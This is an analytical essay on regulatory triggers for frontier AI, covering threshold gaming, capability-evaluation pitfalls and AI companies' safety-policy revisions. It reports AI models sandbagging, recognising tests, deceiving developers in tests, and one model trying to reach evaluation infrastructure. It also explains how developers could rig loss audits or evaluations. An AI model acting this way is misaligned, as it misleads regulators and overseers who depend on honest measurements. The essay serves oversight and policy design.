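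An auditor would notice a missing letter, but a developer could raise the loss more discreetly. It could train the model to give a probability of e^−100, which is practically zero, to one rare token that makes up a thousandth of the test. Each appearance would add about 100 to the total loss, raising the average by 0.1. That is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model would still predict the other 99.9% of the tokens as well as before.

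Auditors could reduce the effect by limiting how much any one token can add to the average. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors also read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to recover abilities the developer has hidden. They think a third party could easily prepare one set of test text for all companies. Training on leaked test text usually makes a model look better than it is, which doesn't help a developer that wants a high loss. But the developer could use the leaked text to choose words for the model to fail on, so the text should stay secret.

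Some changes would be hard to classify even with full access. A developer might have honest technical reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, or to use data that happens to worsen the measured loss in a way that is difficult to undo. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the most blatant gaming and the standard to improve over time, which is plausible if the auditors see the training code from the start.

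Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, thought loss was very easy to game, since a developer could surely raise it while hardly affecting the abilities it cares about. Manheim answered that most other plausible metrics are easier to game, though he agreed that deliberately sabotaging a model's loss on a known dataset would be trivial. Stein-Perlman is right if the developer measures loss on its own text. But if an auditor uses secret text and can inspect the training, the developer would have to worsen the model's predictions across ordinary language, which is harder to do without damaging the model. Manheim also agreed that limiting pretraining alone is insufficient, and preferred a complete halt to training until there are agreed rules.

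### Compute caps and deployment delays

Stein-Perlman's larger objection was that a company barred from training a better model can still discover how to train one. When the limit ends, or a rival steals the discoveries, the postponed progress may arrive all at once. He also doubted that anyone would soon have strong evidence that it was safe to resume. He preferred compute caps, which would limit the computing companies use for AI development, followed by deployment delays, which would make companies wait before putting a new model to use.

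Larsen and colleagues accept that unused progress builds up under a loss limit, but they point out that nearly every slowdown has a similar effect. Companies could later return chips to research after a compute cap, and they would have finished models waiting after a deployment delay. They support a loss limit even in its present form because they consider the extra time worthwhile unless the later burst does more harm than the delay prevents. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research into better pretraining.

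Physical traces such as chips and electricity use would help enforce a compute cap, but they don't show whether a company is doing research or serving customers, so it could label an experiment as ordinary use. A cap on all of a company's computing would remove that option, but it would also restrict harmless services.

Deployment delays depend on dates that only the developer knows. A company could keep making small changes to a model and say that training had not finished, while its researchers already used it. The rule would need to count the delay from a recorded event, such as the end of pretraining, and inspectors would need logs of internal use. Faisal describes a related proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which companies would wait a set number of days after training before using new frontier-advancing models for AI research. In late November, Anthropic postponed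 pretraining its next model by six weeks. Because that decision was voluntary, the company had no incentive to game it, so it is weak evidence of how companies would behave under a binding rule.

### What the measures miss and who holds the data

The measures fail in different ways, so a law could use one to cover another's gaps.

| Measure | What it misses | Who holds the data | Cost of a safer-looking reading |
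|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Better algorithms, distillation, longer use | Developer, with rough outside estimates | Often negative, because efficiency saves money |
| Company revenue | Funded companies without sales, small firms adapting others' models | Company, auditors and tax authorities | Very high for the largest developers |
| Pretraining loss | Reinforcement learning, longer use | Developer | Near zero unless auditors measure it |
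| Compute devoted to AI development | Better algorithms | Developer, with outside evidence of total capacity | Low if companies can relabel research |
| Time before deployment | Theft, and research that doesn't need the new model | Developer | Low unless the clock starts at a recorded event |

Compute and revenue are suitable for deciding which developers to examine, because a regulator can apply them before anyone tests a model, but neither can show that a particular danger has arrived. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover more of the capable models than one of 10^26. It would also cause more false alarms, but these would be tolerable if the only consequence were an examination.

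A low pretraining loss could justify a closer examination, but a high one should not exempt a developer from any duty it would otherwise have. Even this would require giving auditors access to the pretrained model, which customers never see, and companies can restrict what auditors publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A regulator could receive such information confidentially, as bank supervisors do.

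OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves when no rule depended on them, and both gave up some commercial secrecy by doing so. If a low loss could stop a training run, each company would have a reason to publish less or to choose test text that produces a higher loss. A government that wants to use loss as a trigger should secure access to the models and settle how to measure loss before it bases any rule on it.

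## Experiments on AI capability tests

A government can use compute, revenue and pretraining loss to decide which developers to examine, but someone has to test a model to learn whether it can do a particular dangerous task. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that the same model can get very different scores depending on how it is tested.

### Testing the same model with more effort

Letting a model work for longer is a simple way to get more out of it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens per task than testers usually allow and compared each model's final score with its score at the usual limit. The models could keep submitting new answers, and the best one counted.

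| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

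The gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics figure is based on only 12 tasks. Scores on the software tests rose little because testers already allow large budgets for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Extra effort seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

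Hacking is one of those areas. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, one recent model's time horizon at 80% reliability rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the token budget was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14. AISI had earlier used the smaller budget to estimate that these horizons double every 4.7 months. At that pace, the sevenfold increase for the most capable models equals about 13 months of progress. A developer that tested with the smaller budget could therefore report a result that was a year out of date, which would use up the whole 12-month delay in the worked example of the timing rule.

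The token budget also affects how fast the frontier appears to move. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same correction applied to the 4.7-month doubling time, it would fall to about 2.9 months. With a 12-month delay, the trigger should then be set at one seventeenth of the danger level instead of one sixth.

In the threshold model, a developer pays to lower its reading. In these tests, a developer can lower its reading by using a smaller token budget, which saves money because 50 million tokens can cost 20 times as much as 2.5 million. A developer with nothing to hide may therefore choose the smaller budget too.

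The highest score is not always the fairest one, because a danger test should give the model the feedback that a real user would have. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model after each submission whether its answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and nine without it. Someone breaking into a computer gets such feedback anyway, because the attack either works or fails. A novice in a biology laboratory may wait days for a result and still not know what went wrong.

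### Why "not found" proves less than "found"

A genuine success shows that a model can do a task under some conditions, but a failure shows only that the testers did not get the model to do it with the budget and tools they had. For example, AISI built a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that succeeded with more tokens.

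A model's failure on a capability test should reassure a government more if the test usually detects the ability in models that have it. Suppose officials think a model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous ability. If the test detects the ability half the time, a failure only lowers their estimate to 18%. If it detects the ability 90% of the time, the estimate falls to 4%. Testers rarely know this detection rate, but a regulator could estimate it by giving them a model with a planted ability, as suggested for checking evaluators.

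A model that can do a task may also fail a test by chance. If it fails ten independent tries, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). After 100 failures, the limit is about 3%, but an attacker who could make 100 tries at that rate would still succeed at least once about 95% of the time. These limits account only for chance under one test set-up, not for what better tools or more skilled prompting would achieve.

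*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability describes only a test configuration unless it says how the testers elicited the ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their scores as lower bounds and disclose the test conditions. A regulator could go further and refuse to accept that a model is below the trigger until extra effort stops raising its score. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when a tenfold increase in tokens raises the score by less than one percentage point. By that standard, all ten models in AISI's cybersecurity suite were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores were also lower bounds.

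Models also increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, which is another reason to distrust a low score. AISI calls this a key issue for evaluations in general, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening. High scores need checking too, because a model can pass a test by cheating. In one AISI test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, the model tried to get into the evaluation infrastructure.

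### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer that tests many versions of a model can publish the score it likes best. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. These companies could test several variants privately before a release and withdraw scores they did not want to show. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

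Picking the best of many scores raises the published score even if the variants are equally good. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants will on average appear 20 points better than it is.

Developers want high scores on a commercial ranking, but they benefit from low scores on a danger test that could bring in a burdensome rule. The same arithmetic applies when they select the lowest score. Suppose the trigger is 100, a model's true level is 110 and the random error is again 10 points. A single run scores below the trigger 16% of the time. If the developer makes five runs and submits the lowest score, that score is below the trigger 58% of the time, and with 27 runs it nearly always is. If the developer has to submit the average of five runs, the result is below the trigger about 1% of the time.

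Singh and colleagues' findings are evidence that companies select scores when they benefit from doing so, but they don't show that any company has done this on a test for dangerous capabilities. Guarding against it would take little effort, whether or not it has happened. A developer would register each test with the regulator before running it and hand over every result, including those from abandoned variants. Averaging the results would remove only random error, so every run would have to test the version the developer intends to use.

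Training a model on material similar to a test also changes its score. Singh and colleagues estimated that even limited extra data from the Arena could improve results on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms. A developer that knew the style of a danger test could use similar material to train its model to do badly on it, so the regulator has reason to keep past questions secret as well as future ones.

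### One question asked sixteen times

Even an honest developer that reports everything has to decide what counts as passing. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 groups, each with four versions of the same task, and each model answered every version six times. From these answers, they calculated the chance that four answers to each version, 16 in all, would all be correct. This standard is so strict that one wrong answer among a model's 24 for a group lowers its score for that group to one third.

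| Model | Correct on a single try | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be correct. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest came from questions it got right on only some tries.

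A trigger set on a single-try score may therefore miss what makes a model dangerous. If a criminal can try repeatedly and see what works, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success. All 18 models reached 98% or more on that measure, so a trigger based on it would fire for weak and strong models alike. If a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it, consistency matters more. Raising a model's accuracy from 95% to 98% per step nearly doubles its chance of completing a task of 20 independent steps, from 36% to 67%.

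Such small differences are also hard to measure. A trigger set at a single-try score of 96% would fall inside the 95% confidence intervals of seven of the 18 models, so a new set of similar questions could put any of the seven above or below the trigger. A regulator could avoid false precision by running several sets of questions and specifying in advance whether it wants to measure a model's chance of succeeding at least once or of succeeding consistently.

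These figures probably overstate how unreliable the models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. They also don't directly measure performance on dangerous tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer these harmless questions on 1.6% of tries, and counting the refusals as failures lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. On a test about pathogens, refusals could be far more common, and a tester who counted them as failures would mistake a safeguard for a lack of knowledge.

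### From test questions to people in a laboratory

A capability score can be accurate and consistent but still mislead a government about what people can do with the model. The best evidence comes from the eight-week laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without AI. Hong and colleagues chose the AI models partly for their high scores on biology tests, and planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group completed the tasks.

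So few people finished that Hong and colleagues also pooled the results for all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Zhang's computer-based study found a much larger, fourfold gain in accuracy, but the two results are not directly comparable because Zhang measured correct answers rather than physical results. The studies' novices also differed. In Zhang's study, ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, while 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the longer tasks.

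Some of the gap between test scores and laboratory results probably comes from how novices use AI. Experts write the questions in most biology tests and use the right technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check. Novices may get better at using AI, which is a reason to repeat the trial even if the models stay the same.

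The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. By a standard calculation, it would have needed about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. If "no significant difference" counts as a pass, developers therefore have an incentive to run small trials.

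A government can reverse that incentive by exempting a model only if the upper end of the interval is below the trigger. If a rule applies once AI doubles novices' success, the upper end would have to be below 2. Hong and colleagues' interval reaches 2.62, so the models of mid-2025 would not have been exempt, and a developer that wanted an exemption would have had to pay for a larger trial. This approach would also cause more false alarms, in which the rule covers models that do not double novices' success.

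The trial also shows how to limit the testers' discretion. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance and kept the staff who judged the results from knowing who had used AI. After the trial ended, they lowered the pass mark for one task because the original did not suit the materials they had provided. They did this before learning which group would benefit, so the change is less suspect than it would normally be. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial. It had no authority over the design, but it had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. If a trial is to serve as a trigger, the government should receive the result whether or not it is published.

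### Checking a danger score against general ability

A large trial is slow and expensive, so a regulator needs a cheaper way to decide which low scores are suspicious. Because models that do well in most subjects usually do well in related ones, the regulator could plot earlier models' danger scores against an index of general ability, fit a line, and compare a new model's danger score with the one the line predicts.

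Suppose earlier models' scores on a dangerous-biology test typically fall within six points of the line. The line predicts 70 for a new model, but the developer reports 45. That 25-point gap is about four times the usual error, so the regulator sends its own testers. As with Volkswagen's cars, the first evidence of a problem would be that two readings of the same product disagree.

Comparing a model's danger score with the score predicted from its general ability is useful because customers look at general ability, so a company that held it down to make a low danger score seem normal would lose sales. Outsiders can also measure a released model's general ability themselves. However, if a company inflates its general scores by selecting the best variants, the predicted danger score will be too high and an honest one may look suspicious. If every developer has understated its danger scores,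 the predictions will be too low and the check will miss the understatement.

Honest models can also perform unevenly across tasks. In Kelly and colleagues' results, Gemini 4 Hydrogen was more consistent than GPT-6.1 Terra on mathematical and rule-following tasks, at 93% against 87%, but far less consistent on visual ones, at 48% against 71%. Someone who predicted its visual score from its mathematical score would have mistaken this weakness for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Using more tests also makes a false flag more likely. If each test wrongly flags 2.5% of honest models and the errors are independent, ten tests will flag 22% of them at least once.

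The most serious weakness is that a developer can create the same gap by making its model safer. A model trained without dangerous biology data may reason as well as its rivals and still score far below the line. A developer that hides the ability would produce the same two scores. If a large gap led straight to a penalty, developers would have a reason to leave the dangerous knowledge in.

To tell a hidden ability from one the model never learned, inspectors would need the training records, which should show what the developer removed and when. They could also briefly train a copy of the model on related material. The copy should regain a hidden ability faster than it would learn a new one. A fast recovery would show that anyone who obtained the weights could probably recover the ability too. It would not prove deception, because some methods of removing knowledge only suppress it.

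## How AI companies' own capability thresholds have worked

Some developers have safety frameworks that attach consequences to the results of capability tests. The frameworks name abilities that would require the developer to strengthen safeguards before continuing work on a model, or to halt work. The developer both sets the thresholds and runs the tests. Since 2025, several models have come close enough to a threshold for this dual role to matter.

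### If-then commitments

Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay the model until it does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. In his example, X is the ability to guide a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y is a set of measures that stop users from getting such advice and terrorists from stealing the model's weights. Because tests are imperfect, the developer can leave a buffer by acting when test results suggest that the model is close to having the capability. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can support the same commitment, since it requires little of developers if the danger never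 comes.

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 said how they would update their policies, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine said when they would halt deployment, and eight said when they would halt development. Most describe their thresholds in words, though xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish, but lets them define its thresholds.

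### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2025 one of its thresholds was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Since October 2024 the policy had required Anthropic to apply a stronger set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), unless it could show that a model was well below the threshold.

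Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed them, but had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the same day, relays a TIME report that safety evaluators had found Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

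The new safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. They also included more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, which gives the company a chance to notice. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but it has kept them and has committed in its 2026 policy to protections at least as strong.

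This trigger worked without anyone settling whether the danger was real. Karnofsky (2026) acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months later. Anthropic (2026) calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it cannot argue that the risk is low, but those results do not show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. An unclear result was enough for Anthropic to adopt safeguards it could manage, but it was a weak basis for asking governments to impose them on everyone. A government that plans to use such a trigger should therefore decide beforehand what an unclear result will require.

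Anthropic also changed the policy eight days before the release. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people it had to stop. From 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that a few employees capable of stealing the weights would hardly affect it. That argument is sensible for novices, but Karnofsky also writes that protecting the weights from sophisticated employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. The capability threshold stayed the same while the safeguards it required became easier to meet, so an outsider who watched only the threshold would have missed the change.

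### OpenAI's "High" level for biology

OpenAI's framework originally allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The second version says OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. An internal advisory group approves the account of the danger that each threshold is based on.

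According to METR's survey, OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium because it could help experts plan to reproduce known threats, and later described its deep research system as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first product it treated as High. Like Anthropic, OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

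The fixed 2021 baseline prevents one way of gaming the threshold. If a company instead compared each new model with whatever was available on the day of release, including its own previous model, five models in a row could each raise a novice's chance of success by 20%. Together they would multiply it by about 2.5, though no single model would have doubled it. Anthropic's current threshold for new kinds of biological weapon has a similar baseline, for example the best AI models of 2023.

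### The threshold for automated AI research

In March 2025 Anthropic set two thresholds for AI that does AI research. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to produce an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. The higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

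On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised earlier.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the lower threshold. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside comparison of the two versions, that the remaining threshold uses Anthropic's earlier definition of the higher one, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic no longer commits to making the affirmative case, though its new risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

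Anthropic then reworded the remaining threshold twice. In April it specified that AI capabilities as a whole had to advance twice as fast, which is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, for example, doubling the rate means 81-fold growth, or two years' growth in one. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) addressed the case where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace and AI restores it, the threshold is not met, even though AI has made progress twice as fast as it would have been. Anthropic argues that progress might then continue on its existing trend instead of accelerating.

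The July wording narrows the trigger but also makes it easier to check. Outsiders can roughly measure the overall pace of progress, but nobody can observe how fast it would have been without AI. It is still unclear whether Anthropic has met the threshold. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is close to the threshold, and the plausible range extends well above and below it. Anthropic also compares the current rate with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much, a baseline that may be faster than METR's. A model can also meet the threshold by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost.

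### Dropping the commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy said that its safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A footnote allowed an exception in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund report that the second version widened this exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

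Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the general commitment. It separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moves the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research if it has a clear lead or if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures. It must also publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

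Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone would let less careful rivals set the pace. It also expected that it could not meet the higher levels by itself, and cited a RAND report that called the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". The political climate had turned against regulation, and unclear test results did little to change that.

Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives another reason for it that bears directly on gaming. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, perhaps for years, with little visible benefit to the public. In the threshold model, B had become very large. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but his account is rare first-hand testimony that a threshold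 with such serious consequences puts pressure on the judgement of the people who interpret the measurements.

Anthropic reduced B by removing the consequence, which should make its risk assessments more honest but means that crossing a threshold triggers less. A government could instead keep the consequence and give the judgement to someone else. Anthropic's policy does little to hand over that judgement. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about a model's risks. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Version 3.0 required outside review of a risk report only if the report was heavily redacted and covered a model that Anthropic itself had judged to be over the AI research threshold. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request a review.

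### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. In the system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic attributed this decision to the large increase in the model's capabilities. It gave access only to a limited set of partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme.

None of the company's thresholds produced this restriction. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the card's statement that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Some readers concluded that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. A commenter there replied that Anthropic might have seen a specific threat that the policy was not designed for. On either view, the set of triggers was incomplete. The old policy had kept cyber operations under assessment without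 a formal threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the references to them. The restriction therefore depended on the company's discretion.

The timing of the disclosure also caused a dispute. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the discussion came late because partners had access well before 7 April. If only the announcement counted as public deployment, Anthropic was on time. A legal trigger would need to name a recorded event, such as the first use by anyone outside the company. In May Anthropic revised its rules for updates on individual models.

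An early version of Mythos went into internal use on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect. Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision for about a year, so Mythos is unlikely to have prompted it, though the model could have affected the date.

### Learning or moving the line

Anthropic describes its revisions as learning from experience, but its critics think it changes thresholds when they start to constrain it. The table lists some of the changes alongside what was happening at the time.

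| Date | Earlier requirement | Later requirement | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Every six months | Latest tests finished three days late |
| May 2025 | Security against most insiders | Sophisticated and state-compromised insiders excluded | Opus 4 released eight days later |
| February 2026 | Safety case once AI can replace an entry-level researcher | Threshold removed | Opus 4.6 hard to rule out |
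| February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay only in stated competitive situations | Company saw no way to meet higher levels alone |
| July 2026 | Doubled progress, with the effect of a slowdown unclear | Overall pace must double | Internal discussion had raised the question |

The table alone is not enough to judge the changes, as the first one shows. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, it said that the shorter interval had forced teams to rush and that the tests finished late were better for the extra time. That is a good reason to test less often. But at a doubling time of 4.3 months, time horizons grow by a factor of 1.6 in three months and 2.6 in six, so the change also increased how far a model could advance between tests.

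Other revisions made the policy stricter, or stricter in some ways and looser in others. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes. In May 2026 it redefined the threshold for new biological weapons, so that a model must now be able to substitute for scarce world-class experts, whereas significant help to a team was previously enough. The same revision lowered the required damage from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level. Version 3.0 also extended the published risk reports to some internal models. On the whole, Anthropic has increased what it must disclose and reduced what it must do at the higher thresholds.

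Critics object most strongly that Anthropic broke the expectation that its policy was binding. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees presented the policy as binding. Another says that people made career decisions because of it. A further comment is that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He replies that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change a great deal, and that he had hoped it would lead to regulation rather than a voluntary pause. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an open change to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They also note that the change did not lower any safeguards already in place.

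One proposal would address shifting standards with "retroactive" if-then commitments. Developers would ask what they would have promised some years ago, before they knew which models would be affected, and act as if they had promised it. For example, someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI system appeared to deceive its developers, which models have since done in tests. This guards against people getting used to each new ability. But its supporters have to guess what someone would have written in the past when they already know which abilities appeared. Early thresholds can also be poor. Anthropic's first policy treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards, but the company later decided that the level it had chosen did not justify them.

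Anthropic's dated drafts and test results would be better evidence, because they would show whether it proposed a change before or after it learned that a model was close to the threshold. If outside experts with the same evidence but no stake in the company recommended the same wording, that would suggest the change reflected learning. A regulator could also require a developer to report results against both the old and new thresholds for a year after any change. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, everyone could see the effect of the revision and judge the reasons for it. Whether the changes loosen or tighten the policy is weaker evidence, because a company that began with an overly strict policy would mostly loosen it as it learned.

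There are only a few cases, nearly all from Anthropic, which also wrote most of the documents. Anthropic is easier to criticise than its rivals partly because it publishes a log of its changes, so the record is not evidence that other developers have kept their commitments better. So far, the record is consistent both with developers changing their thresholds to avoid duties and with them doing so for good reasons. The changes to the pause and the AI research threshold look most like avoidance, because they removed burdensome duties as Anthropic got closer to triggering them. Anthropic may still be right that those duties were unworkable.

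### Earlier tripwires and extreme security

Part of the difficulty is that a single high threshold makes everything depend on one contested decision. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes triggers based on the lesser abilities a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, arranges these precursors in zones that lead from basic skills to unacceptable risk. A developer would tell a government AI institute as soon as it found a precursor, before releasing the model, and the institute would warn its counterparts abroad. Each zone could also trigger its own safeguards, and standards bodies could standardise the zones across companies.

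Thresholds set at precursors to a dangerous capability give earlier warning, and crossing one imposes less on the developer, who then has less to gain from hiding a result. But a model that became dangerous without developing the precursors would set off none of these thresholds. Many precursors, such as planning over many steps, are also useful in ordinary work, so a strong first response would often be unwarranted. Anthropic used a trigger of this kind in October 2024, when it turned its autonomous replication threshold into a checkpoint that led to more testing and faster preparation. Its current policy says that earlier or more measurable thresholds with lighter requirements "may be sensible".

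The highest thresholds call for security that could stop a state from stealing a model's weights. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, explains in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* why companies find these thresholds hard to write. Companies ask whether a test measures danger beyond what people could already do with a search engine, and which test should represent each threshold. Small companies also doubt that they have the resources to provide the required security. A developer with 30 employees might have to stop its research and assign all of them to security.

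Painter also saw that developers were running out of ways to show that their models lacked an ability. METR had built research tasks meant to take a human expert eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Once a company's models pass every test it can make, the company has to argue that it can control a capable model, which is harder to prove. He expected developers to feel pressure to cross their own red lines because others were crossing theirs, and he wanted any company that did so to say openly that it was no longer managing the risk adequately. For automated research, he suggested basing the "if" on incident reports or on how much a company uses AI in its own work.

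## AI incident reports and usage data

Painter suggests basing a threshold on incident reports, which would draw evidence from real events rather than tests. Incidents often affect people outside the developer, who may notice them and have no reason to hide them. In 2026, however, governments and the public often learned of incidents months late, and much of what they learned came from the company responsible.

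### What developers must report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share almost the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
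- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to bring out such behaviour

Only the last kind can warn a government before anyone is hurt. The laws also apply only to models above their compute threshold.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach and 15 days for most other serious harm.

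| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| What starts the clock | Discovery | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
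| Public access to reports | None | None | None | None |
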